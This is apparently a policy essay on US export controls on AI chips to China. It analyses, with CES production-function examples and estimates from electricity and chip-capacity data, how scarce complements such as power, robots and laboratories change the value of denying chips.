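# Export Controls Beyond AI Chips When Other Inputs Are the Bottleneck

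## Chip export controls and the other inputs AI work needs

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale or transfer of a good, technology or service to foreign buyers, or allows it only under a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's supply of advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. As of December 2026 the rules bar Chinese companies from the most advanced American chips and put somewhat older ones under individual review. Since November they have also covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

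AI work also needs inputs other than chips. A data centre needs electricity, a model that plans chemistry experiments needs a laboratory, and one that plans a factory needs machines and materials. Where one of these is scarce, each extra chip adds less, so withholding chips does less to slow a rival's AI work. American debates over China policy have not settled how far this weakens the case for chip controls, or whether it supports controlling something else.

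### Who issues the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues the controls on chips. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which the president signed in August 2018 as part of a defence bill. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states that the Act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act also lets the bureau change its rules without seeking public comment first, so large changes can take effect suddenly.

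The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and a company that wants to ship one to a restricted destination applies for a licence. Each rule also sets the standard for reviewing applications. This can be a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, or "case-by-case review", which means they weigh each application on its facts. Much of the history of the chip controls consists of moving particular chips, buyers and countries between these two standards.

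### From October 2022 to the H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A second package followed a year later to close loopholes in the first, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary for traders. One loophole involved foreign branches. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even at a site in another country. The bureau restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, and on more chipmaking tools.

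Policy then loosened. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but for a year and a half it issued no replacement. It went further in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The H200 is a powerful chip, though no longer Nvidia's best.

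The January rule allows limited exports to China of a class of chips that earlier rules had aimed to withhold. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance", a score built from its peak speed and the precision of its arithmetic, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments of the product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they are exported.

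In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of the bureau, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because Beijing had been blocking imports while it promoted domestic chips. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, took their first deliveries in August. American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping again. Its interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*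 (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

All of these rules covered the transfer of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent access to them. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia servers and sell computing time over the internet to a customer in Beijing, without any chip entering China or becoming Chinese-owned. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill on the subject, telling colleagues that controls on physical exports do not cover this kind of access. The House passed Lawler's bill, but the administration acted before the Senate did.

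On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The timing was partly due to a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US law.

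The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rule. The rule's main provision applies worldwide and requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, added up across the chips that serve such customers. At the January ceiling of 21,000 points per chip, about 570 chips reach that total, far fewer than an allowance of 100,000. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule simply by spreading a customer's work over several networked buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, such as when the owner of chips bought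 for a local bank begins renting them to a Chinese AI company.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences or "face future export restrictions". Covered chips also now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk of diversion. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) lists the main exemptions: American companies running data centres in those five countries, and systems that online retailers and social media companies use. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The same story reported that the AI Diffusion Rule's long limbo had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

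China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported warm words but no settlement on chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the data centres' deadline.

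Nvidia went further than the rule required. Late in November it told the companies that build servers around its chips to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Huang had already returned, as that title suggests, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) still expected more tightening in *No Red Flags*, an industry analysis of 4 December. They also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and analysts now count chips by the power they draw, which reflects how much chips depend on electricity.

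### Why chips matter for running models

The government has justified the controls largely as limits on training, the long computation that produces a model. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November rule's stated aim, which is to keep companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) But a chip that can train a model can usually run one too, and running models has become a large part of what chips are used for as models have become able to work for long stretches by themselves. The January rule already reflected this by requiring the buyer of H200s to control what outside customers did with them, whether training or inference, which means running a finished model.

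A finished model is a very large file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, but each copy occupies chips for as long as it runs. The amount of AI labour, meaning the work these copies do, therefore depends on the number of chips and on how efficiently the model uses them. If one chip can run ten copies, a thousand chips support ten thousand AI workers. Doubling the number of chips would double the number of workers, and so would halving the computing power each copy needs.

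If AI labour matters as well as training, chip controls can limit how much a rival uses a good model even after it has stolen or downloaded one. The rival needs chips for as long as it runs the model, so the country with more chips has in effect the larger workforce. But these controls are leakier than they look, because gains in efficiency are hard to embargo. *Beyond Chips*, a policy paper from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that clever engineering can offset a shortage of computing power.

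The same paper explains why Washington settled on chips. China already has plentiful data, skilled people and manufacturing capacity. Computing power was one of the few AI inputs that was both scarce and controlled by the United States and its allies. That is a sound reason to start with chips. It shows that the United States can withhold them, but not how much China can do with the chips it has or could have done with the ones it was denied.

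### Complements and bottlenecks

A bakery has one oven, which bakes forty loaves an hour, and bakers who can each shape twenty. Hiring a second baker doubles output, but hiring a third adds nothing because the oven is full. Economists would call the oven a complement to the bakers, meaning an input that makes another input more productive. With three bakers, the oven is also the bottleneck, the input whose scarcity limits output, so more of anything else adds little. If the owner buys a second oven, the bottleneck shifts to the bakers, who can shape only sixty loaves an hour while the ovens can bake eighty.

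Suppose an AI model designs a thousand experiments a week for a laboratory whose staff can run ten. If a foreign government halves the model's chips, the model designs five hundred, and the laboratory still runs ten. The government would have to take away more than 99 per cent of the chips before the laboratory ran fewer. The lost chips still had some value, because the best ten of a thousand designs are probably better than the best ten of five hundred, and spare computing power can be used to simulate experiments. Economists call the degree to which simulation can replace real experiments the elasticity of substitution, and a formula for the value of a denied chip depends on it. But a second laboratory of the same size would double the number of real experiments, which no quantity of chips can do in this example.

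A lot of AI work doesn't need a laboratory. Writing software or proving theorems takes little besides chips and power, so a chip control reduces that work almost in proportion to the chips it removes. The laboratory example applies more when more of AI's value comes from physical output, such as drugs, weapons, factories and more chips.

Electricity has already been the bottleneck in one case, if the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* is right. Most of the H200s licensed to ByteDance and Tencent had to stay in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, and Hong Kong could not power them. A new substation would have helped the two companies much more then than a licence for another thousand chips.

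Electricity, along with the transformers and turbines that supply it, is the first input to examine because every chip needs it, whatever the work. Robots and their components come next, because AI labour needs them to move objects. Laboratory instruments limit how fast experimental science can proceed. Minerals and magnets go into nearly all of this equipment, and China, the target of the chip controls, is the country that can withhold them.

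How much does the United States gain by denying China chips when other inputs already limit what those chips can do? If the gain is smaller than it seems, should Washington control those inputs as well, or would the money and effort be better spent on industrial policy, meaning government action to expand their production at home and among allies? And does a bottleneck only delay the advantage of having more chips, or does it eliminate that advantage? A country with plenty of AI labour but few robots might use that labour to build robots and gain its advantage a few years late. During those years, a rival that has the robots but lacks chips might learn to make them.

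## What a denied chip is worth when another input is scarce

Write C for the amount of AI labour a country can run, and K for the amount it has of some complement, such as laboratories or robots. Choose the units so that one unit of AI labour keeps one unit of the complement fully busy. If neither can replace the other at all, output Y is whichever of the two is smaller:

Y = min(C, K)

Economists call this case fixed proportions.

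Suppose a rival has C = 100 and K = 10. If a control cuts C to 50, its output stays at 10. Once C falls below 10, each further unit of AI labour it loses reduces output by one unit. So when a mild control has no visible effect, that is poor evidence about what a severe control would do, or what the same control will do later. If the rival builds K up to 80 while C is still held at 50, its output will be 50, which is 30 less than it could have produced without the control.

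Few real inputs are this rigid. A chemist who is short of bench time can simulate some reactions, and a factory that is short of robots can use AI to schedule them more tightly. For cases like these economists generally use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, but the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is easier to interpret. If the price of K rises by one per cent relative to the price of C, a cost-minimizing buyer cuts the ratio of K to C by about σ per cent. As σ approaches zero, the function approaches the fixed-proportions formula. When σ is very large, the two inputs are practically interchangeable.

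A one per cent cut in C lowers output by s per cent, where

s = C^ρ / (C^ρ + K^ρ)

When C equals K, s is one half whatever σ is. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so as K shrinks, K^ρ grows and s falls. Chips then matter less to a rival that is short of the complement. If σ is above one, ρ is positive, and s rises as K shrinks.

### A worked example

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the function simplifies to Y = 2CK/(C + K). When C and K are both 1, output is 1. Halving C reduces output to 0.67, a loss of 33 per cent.

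If the rival has only a quarter as much of the complement (K = 0.25), its output is 0.40. Halving C lowers that to 0.33, a loss of 17 per cent, about half the loss in the balanced case. Halving K instead lowers output to 0.22, a loss of 44 per cent. Against this rival, a control on the complement does more than twice the damage of an equally deep control on chips. Even unlimited chips, and so unlimited AI labour, would raise its output only to 0.50.

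With σ = 2, the result reverses. Halving C reduces output by 27 per cent in the balanced case and by 35 per cent when K = 0.25, so chips are more valuable when the other input is scarce. The rival was already using AI labour in place of the laboratories or robots it lacked, and the control takes away some of that labour.

The table gives the loss of output from halving one input, starting each time from C = 1.

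| σ | Halving C when K = 1 | Halving C when K = 0.25 | Halving K when K = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 6% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| 0.61 | 32% | 21% | 41% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 27% | 35% | 19% |
| 2.58 | 27% | 36% | 16% |

Bottlenecks reduce the value of chip controls only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and the scarce input, is below one, and the reduction grows as σ falls. Against a rival with a quarter of the scarce input it needs, the controls are nearly worthless if σ is 0.3 but keep about two thirds of their value if it is 0.61.

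For small cuts, s can be estimated without knowing σ. When a firm buys its inputs freely and minimises its costs, s for each input equals that input's share of the firm's spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on AI that speeds up AI research, derive this rule and use it to measure research effort. A drug company that spends 5 per cent of its research budget on computing would lose about 0.05 per cent of its research from a one per cent cut in computing. But the controls stop Chinese companies from buying all the chips they want at the list price, so their accounts understate what one more chip would be worth to them. Smugglers' prices would be a better guide. For a large cut, such as a halving, σ matters again.

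### Weak links and estimates for the whole economy

Many growth economists put σ below one and explain this with "weak links", the idea that when a product needs many tasks, the one done worst or slowest limits the whole. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a March 2026 essay, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' very large ones to this idea.

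The Stanford economist Charles Jones has done the most to apply to AI the idea that a scarce input limits output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than its 1970s counterpart, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Citing the essay, the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) expects AI to have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

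Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model this idea with many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. If one task is limited, it caps total output even when the output of every other task is infinite. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. To support this, they cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A meta-analysis argues for a mean of 0.3, and two more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also move a task from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

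Their other piece of evidence bears more directly on chips. Computers' share of American private business income was about 3.7 per cent before the dot-com boom and 4.3 per cent at its height. It has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have made that switch as computing got cheaper, and its share would have grown. By the spending rule, a one per cent cut in all the computing American business uses would now reduce its output by about 0.03 per cent.

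That estimate puts a low value on a lost computer, and the value may be too low for a lost AI chip. The computers in those data mostly followed instructions. An AI model that can decide which matrix to invert does a task that Jones described as a weak link, and we can't tell from decades of data on spreadsheets and payroll systems how far such a model replaces people. The data are a better guide to its limits in physical work, because a model that chooses good experiments still needs someone or something to run them.

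Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI tried to estimate σ between work that people can do remotely, which AI could take over first, and work that they must do in person. He used an AI model to classify American job tasks and found that about 34 per cent could be done remotely. He then estimated σ using data from the COVID-19 pandemic, when roughly a third of American workers moved online, yet output fell by only 9.2 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the CES function to these data gave σ = 12.9, which he advised readers to take with "a huge grain of salt". His pessimistic lower bound was 0.5, a value that economists often use for the trade-off between food and other goods. In his scenarios, automating remote work roughly doubles American output at σ = 0.5 and multiplies it more than tenfold at σ = 10.

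The pandemic is weak evidence for the high figure. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they provide little evidence about nursing or bricklaying. Government spending also raised output that year. A σ that fits a shift of a third of the workforce may not hold when AI labour grows a thousandfold. At first, customers can switch towards goods that need little physical work, which makes σ look high. After that, most of what they still want requires machines and manual labour, and the real σ falls.

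Other models settle the matter by assumption. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, allows only values of σ below one between labour tasks because its designers wanted to study bottlenecks, so its results can't count as evidence that the bottlenecks exist. Machines and buildings enter the model through a separate formula in which σ equals one. There, a shortage of machines lowers output but doesn't change the percentage loss from a chip cut, as in the table's row for σ = 1. *GATE* therefore can't test whether a lack of robots makes chip controls pointless, because the answer "no" is built into the formula.

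Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, also sets σ between cognitive and physical work at one, but gives a different reason for the physical bottleneck. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than moving about and handling objects. In Bara's illustration, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. The numbers are rough guesses, but they suggest that robots may lag because controlling them takes too much computing, a possibility that people making the bottleneck argument tend to overlook. In that case more chips would help, and denying them would keep the rival's robots scarce as well, but extra chips would do nothing directly if the shortage is of motors and gearboxes.

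None of these figures comes from observing how a laboratory or factory responds when its AI labour changes, which is what a chip control would alter. For physical production, a σ below one still seems more likely, at least in the short run, because a planning model can do only a limited amount for a factory with no robots. But the evidence doesn't support choosing 0.3 over 0.6, and halving chips causes a loss of 6 per cent at 0.3 and about 21 per cent at 0.6.

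### Estimates for AI research

There are also direct estimates for AI research, but they support opposite conclusions. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily thinking, by people or by AI, can replace the computing power that laboratories use for experiments. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and measured how far the firms shifted towards computing as it became cheaper relative to researchers' wages.

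Their estimate of σ depended on what they counted as the input. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means cleverer researchers could largely make up for fewer chips. When they instead counted the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even though each unit of computing gets cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the fixed-proportions case.

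Both numbers rest on 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Research computing was the weakest variable. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The regression would absorb the error if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a figure that far off gives little reason to trust that it did, and the frontier-experiment result depends heavily on that assumption.

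The high estimate is also sensitive to the method and data used. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing. An estimate below one reverses the conclusion about bottlenecks, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with a margin of error that included one. The frontier-experiment estimate stayed near or below zero in all of these checks.

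No one had settled the question by the autumn of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings "inconclusive". They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing research teams get and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses σ = 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That is the newest figure, but Tadepalli took it from *GATE* rather than measuring it, and the range excludes substitutes.

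The dispute over σ matters less for chip controls than it seems to. Whitfill and Wu were asking whether AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, so they needed to know whether thinking could replace experiments. But chips run both the experiments and the AI models that do more and more of the thinking, so a control that halves a laboratory's chips halves both. In the CES function, halving both inputs halves output whatever σ is. The actual loss is smaller because a chip control doesn't remove human researchers, and because parallel projects partly duplicate each other, so progress falls by less than research effort. Still, a low σ in AI research does not protect a country short of chips, because the thinking that complements experiments also depends on chips.

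Tadepalli's model shows how the cushion that human researchers provide gets thinner. AI can do a share a of research tasks, and people must do the rest. Let L be the human staff and X the AI labour, measured in equivalent researchers. With σ = 0.5, research output is

R = 1/(a²/X + (1 − a)²/L)

as long as AI labour is plentiful enough to cover its share of the tasks. Take L = 1 and X = 10. If AI can do half the tasks, halving X lowers output from 3.6 to 3.3, a loss of 8 per cent, because the people are the bottleneck. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, output starts at 11. Halving the AI labour now spreads it too thin, and people have to go back to some of the tasks it had taken over. Output falls to 6, a loss of 45 per cent. The same chip control does more than five times the damage, and the only thing that has changed is how much of the work AI can do.

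This fits Tadepalli's own simulations, which ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. In 80 per cent of the simulations, the tighter limit was how much work each unit of computing could do, and in the rest it was the share of tasks AI could perform. More chips would directly ease the shortage of AI labour. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so it probably understates how much chips matter to AI research.

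### Which uses a chip control reaches

How much a rival loses from chip controls depends on the rival's own bottleneck. Suppose two countries each have C = 1, with σ still at 0.5. If their chips are halved, the country with K = 0.25 loses 17 per cent of its output, while the country with K = 4 loses 44 per cent. An official in the first country who judged the controls by conditions at home would badly underrate their effect on the second. American companies complain about waiting for power connections, so chips may no longer be the constraint in the United States, but they may still be the constraint in China. Whether China resembles the first country or the second has to be settled input by input.

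If chip factories are running at capacity, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to a Chinese company can go to an American one instead. What the United States gains from the extra chip depends on whether it has the electricity to run it.

So far K has stood for one complement and Y for one kind of output, but a country can move its chips between many uses. Suppose a rival has 100 chips. It can use ten to plan factory work before a shortage of robots makes more planning pointless. It uses the other 90 to write software, where output rises in proportion to the number of chips. If a control takes away 50 chips, the rival keeps ten on factory planning and loses no factory output, but its software output falls by 56 per cent.

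The lost chips still have value despite the robot shortage, because the chips that factories couldn't use were being used elsewhere. The value of denying chips depends on their next best use, which may be software or other work that needs few physical inputs, so the number of chips a bottlenecked industry can't absorb is a poor measure of it. AI research is work of that kind, and companies are putting resources into it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement of July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also expect any self-sustaining acceleration in AI to appear first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier fields lag.

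Cyber operations belong with these uses. Jones argues that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may also speed up its harms. An attacker needs to break only one link in a chain, while a manufacturer has to get every link right. A model that excels at software engineering could do great damage without any robots by breaking into the financial system or a virology laboratory. A rival's shortage of factory equipment is therefore no reason for a government worried mainly about hacking to relax chip controls.

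If the concern is instead how many drones or ships the rival can build, chip controls are less effective as long as machines are the bottleneck and σ is low. Arguments about whether chip controls "work" often stay unresolved because one side is thinking of cyber operations and AI research while the other is thinking of factories, and both can be right about their own case.

Two things weaken this defence of the controls. Software and research have non-physical bottlenecks of their own, such as people to check the results and customers to use them. More important, Beijing can choose which uses to cut. With fewer chips, it could protect its military hackers and best AI laboratories and let AI shopping assistants go without. Its loss would then be the value of the uses it cares about least. The controls would affect the uses that worry Washington only if they cut the chip supply by more than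 those low-priority uses consume.

### Months and years

The value of σ also depends on how long people have to adjust. A laboratory that loses half its computing will run much the same projects a month later, only slower. Given three years, it can hire different people and redesign its experiments. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is 0.3 while the division of tasks between people and machines stays fixed, and capital and labour become easier to substitute for each other once firms can change that division.

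In the CES function, whether time weakens the controls depends on which input the rival is short of. Suppose σ rises from 0.5 to 2 over time. For a rival with plenty of machines and few chips (C = 1, K = 4), the loss from halving its chips falls from 44 per cent to 19 per cent, because it learns to do more with machines and less with AI. For a rival with plenty of chips and few machines (C = 1, K = 0.25), the loss rises from 17 per cent to 35 per cent, because it learns to use AI labour in place of machines and comes to depend on it.

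Those figures hold C and K fixed, but no rival would leave them fixed for years. It would build more of whatever it lacked, and building faster would cost more. *GATE* includes this extra cost for physical capital. If a country can comfortably double its stock of machines in about a year, *GATE*'s formula adds about 5 per cent to the cost of expanding the stock at 10 per cent a year, and 50 per cent to the cost of expanding it at 100 per cent a year. If doubling comfortably takes five years, expanding at 100 per cent a year adds 250 per cent. A rival short of machines can end the shortage by buying more, but doing so quickly is expensive, and until it has finished, many of the chips it was denied would be of little use in its factories.

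## Chips and electricity in China and the United States

Electricity is the easiest of the other inputs to compare with chips, because engineers know how much power each chip draws. China has more electricity than its chips can use. American companies can buy the best chips, but they often wait years to connect a new data centre to the grid. Denying China chips therefore reduces its computing almost in proportion, while a control on power equipment would target its most plentiful input.

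### Rhodium Group's eight layers

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an August report from the research firm Rhodium Group, divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials up to apps. In each layer, it scores the strength of China and of a bloc it calls the G7+ from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). The G7+ includes the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

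| Layer | United States | Rest of G7+ | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (mobile networks, cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices (phones, drones, robots) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

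The scores are mostly market shares converted to a different scale. The G7+ makes all the world's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it scores 4.0 for lithography. Its 83 per cent share of etching machines gives it 3.3. Goujon and colleagues average these scores within groups, then average the group scores within layers. For AI models, they also count test results and downloads of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Those downloads help lift China's score above the American one, although Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023.

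The index shows who supplies what, but its averages can hide bottlenecks. A chip factory without lithography machines gains nothing from a surplus of cleaning machines. China's semiconductor score of 0.6 averages 1.7 for older kinds of chip and 0.3 for the most advanced kind, which AI depends on. The energy score doesn't show how much computing the electricity could support, which Goujon and colleagues work out separately.

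### From 280 gigawatts to 110

They estimate how much electricity each country could supply to data centres in 2030, at $80 a megawatt-hour or less, after meeting the growth they expect in other demand. The estimate allows for current backlogs of transformers and gas turbines. By this estimate, China could power about 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the United States figure. In the near term, much of this electricity could come from existing coal plants. China has been adding roughly 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and most of the plants run well under half the time.

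China can't freely buy American hardware, so Goujon and colleagues adjust for the lower energy efficiency of Chinese chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system built from its Ascend 910C chips, uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 to do the same computing. Dividing 280 gigawatts by 2.5 gives about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equivalent capacity. They conclude that China would still have enough electricity to match total American computing in 2030, if it had the chips.

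The ratio of 2.5 is based on 2025 hardware. Goujon and colleagues took it from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an industry analysis published in April of that year, and assumed that it would roughly hold until 2030. A somewhat higher ratio could reverse their conclusion. If "more than double" means less than triple, the American figure is above 93 gigawatts, and at a ratio of 3 China's electricity would support less computing than America's.

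Estimates for a working Chinese site allow a newer check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a November 2026 profile of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. (An H100-equivalent is the theoretical computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.) Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's computing power at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. Epoch's September ranking of data centres gives Colossus 2 about 946 megawatts. Together, these figures imply that Colossus 2 needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and that Huawei's site needs roughly 2.6 times as much power for the same computing. Because the 7 per cent is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 2.8.

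Horinger supports the old ratio only for older chips, because it runs on the 910C and its predecessor. The next generation may be less efficient. Epoch expects a new building there, fitted with Huawei's Ascend 950, to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts in early 2028, or over 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That projection depends on guesses about how many chips the building will hold.

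*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of Nvidia's new Rubin system do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 when running a DeepSeek model. If Huawei's efficiency did not improve, Nvidia's efficiency advantage over it would grow from 2.5 times to 13.5 times, and China's 280 gigawatts would match only about 21 gigawatts of Rubin data centres. If Huawei doubled its efficiency, they would match about 41 gigawatts. Results from one model on early samples are weak evidence that the 5.4-fold gain holds generally, but the assumption that Nvidia's advantage stays at 2.5 times still looks too favourable to China.

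The ratio also depends on the job. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's system draws only about 1.1 times as much power as Nvidia's per terabyte of memory. Memory often limits how fast a trained model runs more than arithmetic does, so the power penalty may be small for some of that work.

### How few chips China has

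China could power far more data-centre capacity than it can fill with chips. According to Goujon and colleagues, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation as Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC have for 7-nanometre chips. (Smaller numbers mark newer generations.) The comparison is only a rough guide to AI chips because it counts silicon wafers, and many of TSMC's are used for phone chips.

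Output of finished AI chips is a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap is wider in computing power, with 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is below 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 per cent on Epoch's widest margins. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

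The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States bars from sale to China. Two South Korean companies make about 85 per cent of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes the rest. Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch's account, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use up Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, and 80,000 depend on newly smuggled memory. The remaining 240,000, about one in six, use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

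Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processors for at least 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027, and for more than 6 million if yields are good and half its advanced capacity goes to AI. The extra processors would be of little use without enough memory to go with them. Epoch expects that Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Adding ten times as much smuggled memory as China makes in 2028 would raise that to about 11 per cent. At that point the main problem would be that each chip is weak, because SMIC can't get the best lithography machines and so can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC.

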